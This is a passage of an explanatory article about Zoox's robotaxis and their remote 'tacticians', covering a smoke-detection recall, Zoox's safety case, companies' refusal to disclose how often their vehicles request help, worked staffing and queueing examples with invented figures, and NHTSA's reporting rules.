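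The faulty software had been on public roads since April 23. Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall on July 7, and the company released an updated version to the affected cars on July 15. In the meantime, it strengthened its existing measures to avoid driving near active fires. The recall reports don't explain these measures, but if staff can route cars away from a known fire, the cars don't have to recognise the smoke or ask for help.

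A week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US auto safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). It was Zoox's fourth software recall in about 13 months, The Next Web reported. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, discussed the incident on television on August 10, the day paid rides began, and agreed that autonomous vehicles should be regulated, according to Fox Business' *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*. No public comment by Levinson about the incident could be found.

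### Counting bad advice as a risk

Zoox published its safety case two days later. The company still estimates the miles between collisions, injuries and deaths, as Levinson described in 2021, and compares the result with crash data for human drivers on similar roads. The calculation combines the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design and mission assurance, told Axios she believed no other company did this.

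Zoox must update the calculation before any safety-relevant change to its operations, as it would for new driving software. To find out how remote help could go wrong, it uses methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between people and machines even when nothing has broken. This suits the problem because the remote assistant in Austin could have had a working screen and a good connection and still given the wrong answer.

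The safety case is more cautious than Nalevanko's letter. Zoox includes tacticians' mistakes and faulty tools in its estimate of crashes, so it seems to accept that the robotaxi could follow some bad guidance. If the robotaxi rejected all unsafe guidance, a tactician's mistake could delay a trip but could hardly cause a crash.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the ability to reject bad advice matters. Suppose the cars request help once every 1,000 miles and one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, so they get one dangerous answer every million miles. If they reject nine out of ten of these answers, and one in 100 of those they accept leads to a collision, bad advice will cause one collision every billion miles. If they can't reject any, it will cause one every 100 million miles.

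The Next Web pointed out that Zoox doesn't define "significantly safer" than a human driver or disclose its fleet's current score. Axios noted that the safety case reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

Waymo has gone further in one respect, by having the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors visited a centre, examined the training and confirmed that Waymo was following the industry's best practice. The wrong answer in Austin came after 2025, so good procedures don't prevent every mistake.

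Hommes told Axios that three million miles of driving had given Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That distance may be enough to test its estimates of common minor collisions, but it is far too little to measure something that happens once every 100 million miles. For rare crashes caused by bad advice, Zoox has to rely on simulations and tests of its tacticians.

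## How often the vehicles need help

In February 2026, Markey (2026) asked companies how often their vehicles get remote help, for example per mile or per trip. He also asked for the share of these sessions that changed the vehicle's driving plan and for any policies on the ratio of workers to vehicles. All seven companies refused to disclose the frequency, according to Markey's office. Zoox's general counsel, Nalevanko, didn't state it in his published letter or give a reason for leaving it out.

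Levinson's 2021 argument for remote help depended on requests being rare enough for one person to support many cars. He expected each person to support more cars as the software improved, but his prediction doesn't show how often a Zoox robotaxi needs help today.

The rate of help requests affects safety as well as cost, because someone could answer any request wrongly. If the cars requested help every 20 miles rather than every 1,000, and nothing else changed, bad advice would cause 50 times as many collisions.

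### The companies' reasons

Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day and uses the figures to plan staffing. It called them trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing and how it planned to expand. It also argued that the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well its software performs, and said improvements had reduced the number per mile.

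May Mobility wrote that its rate was changing too quickly for past results to be a guide. It added that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so their figures aren't comparable and could mislead people. Tesla skipped the question and cited trade secrets as the reason for its omissions. Nuro warned that details could create security weaknesses or compromise privacy. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora "varies".

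Markey's office argued that cars that often need help still rely heavily on people, which would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It was especially concerned about Tesla, whose remote workers can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

The trade-secret argument is stronger for a breakdown by city and hour than for an annual average, from which a competitor could learn little about why the cars needed help. May Mobility is right that the figures may not be comparable, but each company could still publish its own rate every year and explain what it counted. Without those figures, outsiders can't check Waymo's statement that its rate has fallen.

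Motional came closest to disclosing a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved helping a car around an unusual stationary obstacle. By March 2026, this had fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributed to better lane changes and other avoidance skills. But Motional didn't disclose the number of interactions, so these shares don't show whether the total rose or fell. For example, if there were 1,000 interactions in 2022, about 100 were for other reasons. If that number stayed the same, the total would have fallen to about 106 by March 2026, but if the total stayed at 1,000, interactions for other reasons would have risen to about 940.

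### What a single rate would hide

Waymo wrote that its remote workers' tasks range from checking whether a car is occupied or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Its cars may request more context even when the software could confidently proceed, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A count of all requests would therefore include many that made no difference to the trip.

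Other sessions are rescues. In June 2026, for example, a Zoox tactician guided a robotaxi backwards out of a fire scene. A simple count would treat that session the same as one in which a tactician confirmed that a lane was closed.

Markey cited an older example of how confusing these counts can be, a 2021 Reuters story reporting that a former Waymo remote worker had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey said the reason for the discrepancy was unclear. Waymo may have defined a disengagement more narrowly than the worker did.

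The effect of a late answer also depends on whether the car is moving. Motional wrote that its remote sessions typically happen when the car is stationary or travelling very slowly. Waymo's software keeps making driving decisions while it waits for an answer, so the car may still be moving. A late answer may leave a stopped car blocking traffic, or may reach a moving car after it has passed the place the advice was about.

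A low rate can be a bad sign. The Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas probably didn't request help before it entered the smoke because its software didn't recognise the danger. An update that improves smoke detection may make the cars safer but also make them request help more often. A company could also lower its rate by letting its software act with less certainty before requesting help.

The number of requests per mile also depends on where the cars drive. Suppose two cars each request help once an hour, but one averages 10 mph in a crowded city centre and the other 30 mph on wide suburban roads. The first makes a request every 10 miles and the second every 30 miles, although a tactician would spend the same amount of time on each car.

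Markey's question about how often human input changes the driving plan would separate some of the confirmations from more substantial help. Several other measures would also be more informative than a single rate:

- the speed of the car when it requested help
- the time to an answer, including for the cars that waited longest
- how often the car rejected the advice, and how often staff had to go out to it
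- how often reviewers later found that the advice was wrong
- how often a car should have requested help but didn't

The last of these is probably the hardest to measure, because a missed request leaves no session to review. Zoox would have to search its driving records for such cases, for example by checking what happened each time before a vehicle braked hard.

### How many cars one tactician can support

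The number of cars one tactician can support depends on how often each car needs help and how long each session takes. As an example with invented figures, suppose each robotaxi averages 15 mph and requests help every 20 miles, or every 80 minutes. If each session takes two minutes, one tactician could support at most 40 cars. If the cars request help every five miles, or every 20 minutes, the maximum falls to 10.

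The difference would matter much more to a large fleet. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it recalled its fleet in July 2026, so under these assumptions it would have needed at least three tacticians on duty in the first case and 11 in the second. For 2,500 cars, the number Zoox may now deploy each year, the minimums would be 63 and 250. Zoox would also need more staff to cover other shifts, breaks and training.

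The number of vehicles per remote worker is, on its own, a poor measure of how often the vehicles need help. In February 2026, for example, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any given time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per worker. The ratio on the road would have been lower whenever some of the vehicles were charging or under repair.

Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that a remote worker was on duty. That staffing ratio is compatible with very different rates of requests for help. In a hypothetical case where each request took 30 seconds, workers who never paused could answer one every 2.8 miles, while workers who spent 99% of their time waiting would answer one about every 280 miles.

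### When many cars need help at once

The maximum of 40 cars assumes that requests arrive at perfectly even intervals, but in practice they would overlap. While the tactician spends two minutes helping one car, each of the other 39 has about a 2.5% chance of requesting help. If the requests are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those cars will have to wait. The tactician also has no spare time to clear a backlog.

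If the tactician supports 20 cars instead, the work takes up only half of their time, but about half of the requests still arrive while the tactician is busy with another car.

A shared queue greatly reduces waiting. If ten tacticians support 200 cars between them, each is still busy half the time, but someone else is usually free, so only about 4% of requests have to wait. Waymo's workers return to a shared pool after each request. Zoox can transfer sessions between centres, which would spread the work in a similar way.

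A shared queue works less well when the requests have the same cause. If a power cut turns off traffic lights across a city, many cars may request help at once. Suppose 60 of the 200 cars do. Ten tacticians can help ten cars every two minutes, so the last ten will wait ten minutes before anyone begins to help them. If those cars are stopped in traffic, they may block other robotaxis, which could then request help as well.

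Zoox's measures for busy periods (taking robotaxis out of service, adding tacticians and transferring sessions between centres) are sensible but limited in a sudden surge. Taking cars out of service prevents further requests but doesn't help the cars already waiting. Extra tacticians have to be close enough to start work quickly, and another centre can take over sessions only if its own staff have time.

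Floods can also affect many cars at once. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because of flooding, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). It is unclear from the headline whether remote workers were overstretched, but suspending a service before more cars get stuck is an extreme version of what Zoox says it would do when its tacticians are too busy.

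### What Zoox has to tell the regulator

NHTSA has been able to learn much more about Zoox's use of remote help than Markey could. The 2025 permission required Zoox to send the agency a monthly list of every unplanned human input, including simple confirmations, that helped a car continue its trip or deal with a situation it couldn't manage alone.

For each input, Zoox had to report what had prompted it, the time, location, weather and software version, and the car's speed just before the input. It also had to report how many miles each vehicle had driven that month. NHTSA could use this data to calculate how often the cars received help per mile, how often they were moving at the time, and whether a new software version had changed the rate. Zoox had to keep video of every listed event for at least four months, and NHTSA could request it.

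These reports would still not show every request, since a car might resolve the situation itself before anyone replied. The reports went to NHTSA, which did not require Zoox to publish them. NHTSA limited Zoox to 50 of these vehicles on the road at a time until the company had submitted a full month of data, provided some further metrics and met with the agency. The description of those metrics is blacked out in the public copy of the permission.

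That permission has since expired, and the exemption for paid service has its own conditions. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that it can update and expand as Zoox's technology matures, according to its summary of the exemption. Claims Journal reported that Zoox must provide additional information about problems such as crashes and inappropriate stops, and publish maps of where its vehicles operate. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety issues.

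Neither the summary nor the article mentions a requirement to report routine remote help, although the detailed terms may include one. Reports of inappropriate stops would reveal some cases in which help came too late or didn't work. They would miss cases in which a robotaxi stopped briefly at roadworks, received a new route and drove on, which an overall rate would have to include.

Safety groups have raised similar complaints about other data. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's case for operating without standard controls, according to Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pointed out that most companies don't report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.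 It also said there was no clear standard for which incidents companies must report. A public figure for remote help would need the mileage and an agreed definition of what counts as help.

Markey noted that a few state laws already require companies to disclose some information about remote workers. At the federal level, NHTSA is updating its technical guidance on automated vehicles, which covers remote assistance, for the first time since 2017. If the agency defined what counts as a request, a confirmation and a change to the driving plan, companies would find it harder to argue that their figures can't be compared.
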